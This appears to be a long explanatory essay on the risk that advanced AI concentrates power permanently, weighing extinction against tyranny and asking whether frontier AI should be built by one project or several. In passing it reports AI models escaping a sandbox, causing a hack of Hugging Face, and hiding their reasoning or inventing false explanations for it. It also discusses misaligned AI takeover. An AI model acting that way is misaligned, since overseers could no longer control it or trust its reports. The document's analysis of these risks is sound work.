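*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post by a pseudonymous writer, gives the most detailed recent estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems do what their controllers intend.

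More than half of the 23% comes from scenarios involving a national leader. The writer thinks the two most likely are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI and that an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Scenarios involving only a company's leader total about 8%, mainly because a government could see the company becoming too powerful and would have the means to stop it.

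The ranges are wide. The post combines the writer's gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Dividing a question into parts can reveal an inconsistency, as it does with Caplan's 25%, but the estimates for the parts are still judgements. If the writer overestimates how easily leaders can escape legal limits, the estimates for several routes could be too high.

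80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, reaches a much lower estimate in its article on stable totalitarianism. It assumes that even a dictator who had the technical means to entrench his rule and tried to would succeed only 5% of the time, partly because the rest of the world would resist.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A world totalitarian government arises within a thousand years and lasts at least a thousand | 5% |
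| 80,000 Hours | Stable totalitarianism, over roughly the next century | Below 1% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future, given superintelligence this century and solved alignment | About 23% |

Some of the gap comes from the definitions. Twenty-five people could control the future without terrorising anyone, and a totalitarian party could have millions of members. The 23% also has to be multiplied by the chance that its two assumptions hold. Someone who thought that chance was 50% would get about 12%, plus whatever risk they saw if either assumption failed. Even after these adjustments, there is probably still disagreement about how often a leader with a decisive advantage in AI would lose it.

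### Would a world government decay?

In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson thinks people have overlooked a reason to expect a world government to fail, which he calls rot. He compares government to large computer programs. Programmers add features haphazardly, so parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other and changes become harder to make. Eventually the owners give up and write a new program. Laws also become more tangled and harder to change, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. But biospheres and industries with many competing firms keep renewing themselves. Hanson leaves open which group a world government would belong to, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

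Past states give his suggestion some support. A government with a constant 0.5% chance of ending each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need an annual risk of about 0.07%, and to have an even chance of lasting a million years, about one in 1.4 million. But the historical record includes invasions, mutinies and disputed successions, which AI is supposed to prevent, and we don't know how much risk would remain without them.

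A system can also decay without ending. Hanson himself says that a firm's chance of closing does not seem to rise with age, even though its growth slows. Old firms and programs usually disappear because better ones replace them. A world government would have no rival to replace it, so it could stay in power while getting steadily worse at everything else.

There is probably a limit to this, because a regime that depended on AI would have to keep its chip factories and power stations working. If its rules became too tangled for that, it would have to rewrite them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Each rewrite would give somebody a chance to change the regime's goals. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest having the stored mind check every change. That might work, but the whole regime would then depend on that mind's judgement about situations its founders never imagined.

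### Would rivals or cultural change prevent it?

Competition is the more familiar obstacle. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other in AI capabilities. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, income is also spread out, with no country earning more than a quarter of the world's total and no company earning as much as 1%. This supports Caplan's doubt that one party could keep a breakthrough to itself.

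But Cotra thinks the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If research went ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed. Whether rivals could catch up would depend on how soon they got the same acceleration, and on whether the leader could turn better software into weapons and factories before they did. Their ability to catch up is also part of the dispute over whether one project or several should build the most advanced AI.

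Some people expect culture to undo lock-in even without rivals, because every generation changes its values a little. Hanson argues in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that strong government can make this drift worse, because places that can function with little competition adapt less, and their cultures may become dysfunctional. He expects places with better-adapted goals to do much better in the long run, but this can correct the problem only if there is more than one place.

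Drift also has to reach whoever holds power. In the scenario of *AGI and Lock-in*, the public could adopt entirely new values and still have no way to act on them, because the regime's AI workers would not share those values. The rulers might change their minds, since twenty-five people who lived for centuries would surely quarrel, and some might come to regret what they had done. That could end the original policies while leaving everyone else just as powerless, because the rulers could stay locked in power even as their values changed.

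Competition might also cause people to lose control permanently. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies have served human interests largely because they needed people to work, fight and pay taxes. If AI can do these jobs better, organisations that keep using people will lose to those that don't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to serve its citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it or staging a coup, even in a world with many rival states and companies, and there would be no tyrant whose death might restore people's influence.

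## How should the risk of extinction be weighed against the risk of permanent misrule?

Suppose a strong central body would make extinction less likely but permanent tyranny more likely. Whether to create it depends on how much it would change each risk and on how bad the tyranny would be.

Let Sc be the chance that humanity survives under centralised control, and Sd the chance under dispersed control. Let p and q be the chances, if humanity survives, that some person or group captures the future permanently under centralised and dispersed control respectively. Finally, let v be the value of a captured future, on a scale where a free future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Centralised control is better on average if

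Sc × [1 − p(1 − v)] > Sd × [1 − q(1 − v)]

Each bracket gives the average value of surviving, which is 1 minus the loss from capture multiplied by its probability.

In a purely illustrative case, dispersed control gives an 80% chance of survival and a 5% chance of capture, and centralised control raises the chance of survival to 95%. The table shows the highest chance of capture at which centralised control would still be worth having.

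| Value of a captured future (v) | Break-even chance of capture (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.9, almost as good as a free one | None: centralised control is always better |
| 0.5, half as good | 36% |
| 0, no better than extinction | 20% |
| −1, as bad as a free future is good | 12% |
| −10 | 6% |

The break-even never falls below about 4%, however terrible the captured future, because below that level centralised control would make both capture and extinction less likely than dispersed control would.

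These results depend heavily on the 15-point gain in survival. If dispersed control gave a 94% chance of survival, the break-even at v = 0 would fall from 20% to 6%. Anyone who asks people to accept a large risk of tyranny therefore has to show that centralised control would greatly reduce the risk of extinction.

### How bad would a captured future be?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In a permanent dystopia, civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form, "with little or no value". In an interview with Fitch, Ord gives the example of "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and enslaved people. By this definition, a ruler who prevented extinction by enslaving everybody for ever would have replaced one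 existential catastrophe with another.

Ord's category covers only drastic losses, where v is near or below zero. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a milder loss. Terrorists have gained weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also entrench more authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, favours the world government. But the expected value of the future is higher without it, at 0.99 compared with 0.95.

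Bostrom's rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. He has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would keep improving until they came close to the best path. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide up the future and use their shares well or badly. Either could produce a future of intermediate value.

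A captured future could also be much worse than extinction, if a ruler wanted to make people suffer or didn't mind causing suffering. We should use an average for v across possible captured futures, and a small chance of a terrible one can lower that average a lot. Suppose nine in ten captured futures would be worth 0.6 and one in ten would be worth −5. The average is only 0.04, and the break-even chance of capture is about 21%. It would be 44% if we considered only the typical captured future and set v at 0.6.

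Ord also allows for dystopias that most of their inhabitants want, for example because they have come to believe in a harmful ideology. Elections would be little protection against such a future.

### Does it matter how many people rule?

The value of a captured future probably depends on how many people hold power and how much they differ. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this for a distant future in which power-holders bid for resources in space. Most care only about what happens fairly near them. A few want to fill the remote galaxies with flourishing beings, which the model assumes is the right goal, and a few want the same galaxies for something incompatible. These two minorities share the remote galaxies in proportion to their numbers.

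Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to each minority. With 25 power-holders, the chance that either minority is present is about 0.5%, so the expected result is about 0.25% of the possible value. The expected result rises to about 43% with 10,000 power-holders, then levels off near 50% because each new person with the right goal tends to come with a new rival.

More power-holders also make it more likely that one of them wants to destroy everything. If a single person could do so, and between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million would, Forethought finds that the best number of power-holders is around 10,000. Across all its models, the range is 10,000 to a million.

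Even a million people would be only about one in 8,000 of those alive today, so the result is hardly an argument for democracy. But Forethought warns that its figures depend heavily on guesses and leave out both the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of worse people to seize it, which it expects to favour having more power-holders. The models also assume that power-holders differ as much as randomly chosen people, whereas members of a small group that staged a coup would probably have similar backgrounds and views.

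A simpler benefit, which needs far fewer people, is that rulers who are one another's equals can challenge each other's values, while a lone dictator may hear only from people who depend on him. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of power-holders from one to between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to each other and don't surround themselves with flatterers and sycophantic AI systems.

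### What is a safer century worth?

So far, survival has been a single event, but people who get through one century still face the dangers of the next. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model from Ord's work to calculate the value of making only the present century safer. Each century of human existence has the same value u, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the whole future is

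u(1 − r) + u(1 − r)² + u(1 − r)³ + … = u(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survivors gain the century itself, worth u, and a future worth u(1 − r)/r, which together come to u/r. The benefit is therefore fr × u/r = f × u. The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk makes the cut more likely to prevent extinction but shortens the expected future that follows. Halving the risk for one century is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

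This matters for emergency rule because permanent tyranny would ruin the whole future. Suppose a ruler would halve this century's extinction risk, but the future would be worth nothing if he became a permanent tyrant. If the risk is otherwise 20% per century, the future is worth 4.5 centuries with a ruler who does not become a tyrant and 4 with no ruler. His rule is then worthwhile only if the chance of permanent tyranny is below about 11%. If the risk is 2% per century, those values are 49.5 and 49 centuries, and the limit falls to about 1%.

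The long-run case for centralised control therefore needs a lasting fall in extinction risk. Cutting that risk from 20% to 2% in every century would raise the value of the future from 4 centuries to 49. But if the control has to stay in place to keep the risk down, the danger of capture lasts just as long. With a 5% chance of permanent capture each century, the future is worth only about 13 centuries. Cutting the extinction risk further, to 0.1%, would raise that to about 19, compared with 999 if capture were impossible. Once extinction is unlikely, most further gains have to come from making capture less likely.

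Temporary control could still have enormous value if the danger were also temporary. *High risk, low reward* considers a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but later falls to a very low level. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity would very probably die out before the period ended anyway.

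Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, greater wealth or settlements in space would end the danger soon. He also doubts that political unity would. If a country with 5% of the world's population merged with all the others, its government would be responsible for twenty times as many people, so preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important to it. For China or India, the figure would be only about six. Both are far less than the argument needs. However, he sets aside the possibility most relevant to centralised control, that advanced AI could put civilisation under a single entity capable of managing all these risks, because assessing it would take more space than his paper allowed.

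Thorstad's critics reply that nobody should be confident that risk will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of lasting a billion years. Even a modest chance of a safe future changes the result. Suppose the risk has a 10% chance of falling to 0.01% per century after this one, and otherwise stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. This is a strong reply to Thorstad, but it doesn't clearly help the case for a central ruler, because a permanent tyrant would take away the same long, safe future.

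### Does survival keep our options open?

People often give priority to preventing extinction because survivors can still correct their mistakes. The argument also appeals to people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good or bad. They reason that we should keep civilisation going while we learn more, because our descendants could still choose to end it, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction.

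*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that people in the worst futures are the least likely to be able or willing to use that option. If they could reflect carefully and agree on what to do, their world would probably not have become so bad. The post recommends putting some effort into improving the futures in which humanity survives. It does not conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely.

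The objection applies to permanent misrule. People under a permanent tyrant are alive, but only the tyrant can change anything important. If they have a real chance of overthrowing him, the capture is not permanent and should not count towards p. Keeping options open is therefore a good reason to prefer temporary tyranny to extinction, but not a reason to prefer permanent tyranny to extinction.

It is also a reason to delay decisions that nobody could reverse. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests clauses that would make major treaties lapse unless governments renewed them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. But such delays leave people free to ruin the world as well as improve it. Someone mainly concerned about extreme suffering might prefer a permanent ban on torture to letting every generation decide the question again.

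### Could we secure survival first and settle values later?

Some writers hope to avoid the choice by proceeding in stages. According to *What is existential security?*, Ord wants humanity to first reach a point where existential risk "is low and stays low", then reflect at length on what to do with the future, and only then act on the answer.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, applies a similar idea to a small group with AGI. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (So8res, 2022), he expects that some people will need to carry out a "pivotal act", a single action big enough to end the immediate danger, such as stopping everyone else from building an AI that could kill us all. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, he thinks the task falls to whoever is in a position to do it.

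Soares agrees that a small group should not decide how the long-run future goes. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morals 2,000 years ago. He thinks the group should end the emergency and then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral growth. He is fairly optimistic that it would, because a group able to build safe AGI would have shown unusual competence and good sense. He also says the serious researchers he knows already want to avoid imposing their own values.

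The obvious objection is that the group may not give up its power. Its members would hold more power than anyone in history when the time came to keep their promise, and nobody could force them to keep it. By then, a government or a company's owners might also have replaced the researchers Soares trusts. Even an honest group could keep finding reasons to wait, since the group itself would decide whether the danger had passed. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes how a dictator whose power was secure for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use AGI to make his rule permanent.

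On the illustrative figures, if a captured future is worth nothing, centralised control is justified only if its chance of capture is at most 20%. If the group promises to hand power back, and society would then face the same 5% chance of capture as under dispersed control, the chance that the group keeps its promise must be at least 84%. The danger of extinction would also have to be over by then, because most of the gain in survival would disappear if it returned as soon as the group gave up control.

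Other critics doubt that the group could hand the future to a neutral process. Somebody has to decide whose views count, how to resolve disagreements and which kinds of persuasion are fair, and different answers could lead to very different futures. Soares's defenders reply that he only wants to avoid favouring the group's own values, and that a process that gives everyone a say would do this much better than following one dictator's preferences. That seems right, but the group would still make at least one decision with permanent consequences before anyone else could review it. Safeguards on interim power could help only if they were in place before the group acted.

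### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

We have no large sample of civilisations from which to calculate how often they end in tyranny. Ord tells Fitch that we have to rely on "evidential probabilities", judgements based on the best available evidence and reasoning. He acknowledges that this can lead to overreaction, and that institutions determined never to fail might "protectively overreach" and diminish humanity's potential in a different way. Caplan's estimate of 5% is below the 20% break-even point and the later estimate of about 23% is above it, but the two figures are for different outcomes.

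If you are unsure about the chance of capture, you can average your estimates, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Suppose you think 5% and 50% are equally likely. The average is 27.5%, which is above the break-even chance at v = 0, so centralised control is worse in expectation, even though you think there is an even chance that the true figure is 5% and centralised control would be clearly better.

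The survival estimate is just as doubtful. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that mass surveillance would be good only if a government used it to stop the pandemic and did not later use it to do greater harm, and that no familiar form of government is likely to meet either condition. If centralised control raised the chance of survival by only half as much as expected, that chance would be 87.5% instead of 95%, and the break-even at v = 0 would fall from 20% to 13%.

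These errors may also occur together. A corrupt or incompetent body would be worse at preventing disasters and more likely to fall into the wrong hands. But a very competent body could be dangerous too, because the powers that let it stop every terrorist would also let it stop every opponent. We therefore can't assume that a body with a high Sc would have a low p.

Extinction and permanent tyranny could each be the worst case, so preparing for the worst case doesn't settle how to weigh them. Measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other are easier to judge. Better vaccines and protective equipment, for example, would raise the chance of surviving a pandemic without giving anyone much new power over others. Such measures are worth having at any value of v above zero, and they weaken the case for centralised control because they raise Sd.

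### Do rights limit these calculations?

All these calculations allow a large enough benefit to outweigh any wrong done to particular people. Robert Nozick rejected this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal and are not goods to add to the total. On this view, a ruler may not imprison innocent people to make humanity's survival more likely, even if his figures are correct. Lowering v to reflect the injustice would not answer the objection, because a large enough gain in the chance of survival could still outweigh the injustice.

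Nozick left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to catastrophe. Threshold deontologists think rights can be overridden when enough is at stake. Certain extinction would surely pass any such threshold. But a ruler can normally only offer to lower the probability of extinction, perhaps from 2% to 1%, and it is much less clear whether that is enough. If any reduction were enough, rights would protect almost nobody, since nearly any policy might lower the probability slightly.

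Rights do not rule out all coercion, though. People also have a right to protection from anyone who might release a deadly virus, so a government that never inspected laboratories would fail them. A court can review an inspection or a quarantine, and voters can change the law behind it. Permanent rule removes both remedies. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By this standard, a generous permanent ruler would still wrong his subjects, even if they lived nearly as well as free people.

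On a rights-based view, extinction wrongs the people it kills but not those who would have lived later, because people who never exist have no rights to violate. Permanent misrule wrongs every later generation. Someone who counted only rights violations might therefore conclude that permanent misrule is worse than extinction, even under a fairly mild ruler. That is hard to accept, because most people who have lived under tyrants wanted to go on living and to have children.

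## Should the most advanced AI be built by one project or several?

The choice between centralised and dispersed control already arises in deciding how many organisations should build the most advanced AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government AI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. By February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for government control for a different reason, objecting to leaving a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of "oligarchs".

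Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether to merge the leading Western projects in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note. By "Western" they mostly mean American. A merger could mean combining all the projects or closing all but one, and either would need a great deal of government involvement.

### Would a single project race less?

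Companies that compete to build AGI have a reason to move fast and neglect safety. A merged project would have no Western rival, but Hadshar and Davidson think merging would reduce racing less than it seems. Teams inside the project might still compete, and a government could limit racing between separate companies by regulating them. Rival companies also have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

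Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this second kind of competition a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in that practice. He also concedes that commercial pressure to cut corners is very real, and that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. This is an executive's account of his own strategy, so it is weak evidence that the strategy works.

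Events in 2026 are better evidence. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks and moved over 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Competing companies can evidently slow down without merging. But a pause in September, which followed a series of safety incidents, created a real competitive disadvantage, according to an OpenAI statement relayed in the Chinese news report *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (凤凰网, 2026).

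OpenAI's leaders want shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits based on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from letting models reason step by step. Getting every frontier developer to agree is also likely to be difficult, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. A merged project would avoid this problem within the United States, but not with China.

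Pooling America's computing power in one project could lengthen or shorten its lead over China, depending on how China responds. Suppose the leading American project would reach superintelligence in 24 months and the leading Chinese one in 30. If pooling cut the American time to 20 months and nothing changed in China, the lead would grow from six months to ten, and the project could use the extra time for safety. But if China pooled its own projects and sped up by the same proportion, it would need 25 months, and the American lead would shrink to five.

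Hadshar and Davidson expect China to speed up its AI development. They add that bureaucracy and the loss of competition could slow the American project, and that China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A project meant to beat China might also be politically harder to stop at the most dangerous moment, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its justification was fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious programme, but the work went on, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign on grounds of conscience.

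### Would it be harder to steal from?

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's safeguards. A single project would have fewer security systems for thieves to attack and would probably get better protection from the government. It would also be a more attractive target, and spies might start earlier and try harder.

If each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them does. A merged project could therefore be more than twice as likely as any one company to have its weights stolen and still be safer than the three companies together. If government security standards cut each company's risk to 3%, however, the combined risk falls to about 9%, and the merged project would have to reduce its own risk to that level to be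 as safe.

Hadshar and Davidson think a government could secure several projects, but they admit they are not experts. Critics reply that a thief has to break into only the least secure company, and that more projects mean more insiders who could leak secrets or spy. Three companies may also rely on three sets of software, each of which somebody has to check.

A single project with military security can still leak. Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the Manhattan Project passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. This fits with what Hadshar and Davidson expect, which is that merging projects would do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources for a long effort and would have a stronger motive.

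### Who could check a single project?

The main argument against merging is that it would remove checks on the project's power. Competing companies have the expertise to notice each other's malpractice and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good products to survive, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. It would probably also work more closely with the government than any one competing company could, so the monopoly and the government would be less able to check each other.

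Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases, one person makes decisions that could eventually harm millions. While there are several companies, their heads can at least watch one another. If the companies merged into one project that answered to the president, the same person would control both the nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI.

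A government could design a merged project to restore some of these checks. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, require the project to publish its risk analyses, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt such rules would last, because the project's survival would not depend on them, and they ask what would stop it from ignoring them once it had enormous power. They also think secret loyalties in AI systems would be harder to detect in a single project.

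### A tentative verdict and its critics

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging projects into one is probably harmful on balance because it risks concentrating power. They are more confident that nobody should be very sure merging would be good, and that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Or several companies could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

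The strongest objection concerns the risk that AI takes over. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose it is 8% with several projects, and a merger would halve it but double the risk of permanent dictatorship from 5% to 10%. The chance of avoiding both is then about 87% with several projects and 86% with one, so a merger is slightly worse. If the takeover risk is instead 50% and a merger would still halve it, the chance is about 48% with several projects and 68% with one, so a merger is much better. People who agree about politics may therefore disagree about merging because they disagree about how hard it is to align AI. The objection also assumes that a merger would halve the takeover risk, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt.

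Other critics say that a merger would greatly slow progress, which they count as an advantage because it would leave more time for safety research. They point to nuclear fusion, where they think progress stalled after one reactor design won most of the government money, though others blame a lack of suitable magnets and materials. The reply is that bureaucracy would also slow the safety work and make the project less competent, so a deliberate pause would be better than general inefficiency. Both sides are arguing from other technologies, because nobody has merged several leading AI companies.

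Some people support a well-designed merger because they think training will become too expensive for more than one project, so a merger will happen anyway. But if training costs each company $50 billion and the market is worth $120 billion, two companies can split the market and both make a profit. Competition law also discourages monopolies. Hadshar and Davidson add that governments can get involved without merging projects. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but Anthropic remained a separate company.

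### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Even with several projects, one of them may reach AGI first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how that project could become a world government without anyone having set out to create one:

1. The project knows how to align its AI and has to decide whom the AI will obey. The obvious choice is its own governing board.
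2. AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows, a process known as an intelligence explosion.
3. Unless others act quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world completely.
4. The project then decides what happens next, including whether to give any power back.

Forethought thinks such an advantage might let the project automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence, though it calls this speculative. The argument holds only if AI progress is very fast, continues for a long time and depends little on outsiders. If progress is slower, competitors can catch up, and if the project needs somebody else's chips, the supplier can bargain. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion on this scale, but Forethought thinks the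 evidence does not rule one out.

If this scenario is plausible, Forethought argues, it strengthens the case for a project with the following features:

- **Government leadership.** Companies did not design their boards to govern political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. A government would probably seize a private project anyway, in haste and without allies.
- **Several governments.** If one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.
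- **A coalition of democracies.** The United States is unlikely to give a global body much power. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join.
- **An interim arrangement.** Members would renegotiate it after a set number of years, when they had thought more about how to govern a world with AGI.
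- **Fixed and weighted votes.** With one vote per person, a country could gain control by rapidly creating digital citizens. With one vote per country, people in small countries would have far more power than Americans.
- **Benefits for outsiders.** Countries that feared subjugation might steal the weights or attack the project, so they would need a share of the gains and credible promises of sovereignty.

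Forethought does not claim that these features are best all things considered. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people makes the number of people represented 100 million times larger, while then including everyone makes it less than 100 times larger again. This is a reasonable point about the variety of values a government might reflect, but it does little to address fairness to the billions of people a coalition would leave out.

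The coalition Forethought prefers would make dictatorship less likely but could make a world government more likely. A private company is the least likely of the three to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. No higher authority can take over a national project, but other countries can threaten it or withhold chipmaking equipment. A coalition that includes those countries would face much less of that pressure.

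Its example of an interim arrangement is Intelsat, an international consortium for communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements in 1964, with the United States holding about 61% of the votes. In 1973, its members replaced these with permanent agreements that gave the United States a smaller share. But the other members had bargaining power because they could have built their own satellites. If the first AGI project had a decisive advantage, outsiders would have nothing to bargain with in a renegotiation.

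### The effect of holding decisive power

Some critics compare a single AGI project to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who mean to use it for good. They argue that most of us behave well partly because we depend on others of roughly equal power, who can refuse to work with us, shame us or resist us. A project that no longer needed anyone would be free of these pressures, and it would attract people who want power. The same reasoning applies to organisations.

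The critics also think it is wrong for any group to gain that much power over everyone else, even if it uses the power kindly. Companies normally gain influence by selling things people want, and activists by persuading people, but a project that suddenly became able to overrule everybody would have done neither. An international coalition would be more legitimate, but only if the public agreed to it and could oversee it, which would be hard to arrange during a few months of very fast progress.

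If there were several projects, each would have to answer to the others, though a small number of them might collude. Letting many companies sell a single project's models helps less, because the project could withdraw its permission. The comparison of a single project to the Ring is deliberately one-sided. Its supporters accept that a single project might still be the best option available, and mainly want the people who choose it to recognise what is bad about it. They explain how power corrupts but don't estimate how much or how often.

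### Strong models inside companies

The leading AI companies are separate, but very few people can use the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. It says many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones entirely. It also claims that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a false explanation for it. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, including for this last claim.

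Some of the evidence about unreleased models is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Employees and other researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Keeping them internal would make it harder for criminals to misuse them, but it would not protect the public from a model that escaped or a company that used one to gain power. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would also give two or three companies much of the exclusive access that Hadshar and Davidson fear from a merger. In February, Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei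 expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei had already expressed discomfort with the "overnight" and accidental concentration of power in the industry.

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally. If a model were too dangerous to sell, the company could not use it either. That would remove the advantage of secrecy, but it could stop companies from using their best models for safety research. She also suggests making companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and having a third party check this. She prefers both measures to trying to keep several companies level, which is hard to do precisely and leaves less time for safety because it tightens the race.

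### How long does holding back a model work?

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a few months behind the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model matched the general capability that public closed models had reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months in September.

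Open models appear to lag somewhat further behind closed ones in hacking ability. In July AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months for a newer open model. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

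All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use, so the gap with the companies' internal models must be longer. The gap could also grow if companies stop releasing their best models. Chinese developers have kept up partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires access to the stronger model.

### Restricting access or strengthening defences?

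The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on making society resilient to misuse. Restricting who has a capability requires control over everyone able to develop it, and their number grows as costs fall. It also leaves the world dependent on a few suppliers, whose failures would affect everyone. A model also often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A marketing email written by a model may look much like a scam email, so it makes sense to put some of the defences in email filters and banks.

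Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. The recent jumps in AI's hacking ability leave much less time. Whether a few months' restriction is useful depends on how quickly defenders can make use of that time.

Defence is more promising in software. Cotra notes that AI can now find a huge range of flaws in important software, and that developers have to use AI to find and patch them fast enough. A company can send a patch to millions of computers within hours, so if defenders get a new model first, even a four-month head start could be enough to fix many of the flaws it finds. But owners have to install the patches. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but many computers still lacked the patch two months later, when the attack disrupted hospitals across England. Restricting a dangerous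 capability to one trusted body also failed in that case, because the US National Security Agency had known about the flaw and kept it secret for its own use until somebody leaked its hacking tools.

The Decoder reports a warning from AISI that open models will leave defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. These models are cheap to run, it says, and their safeguards are easy to bypass.

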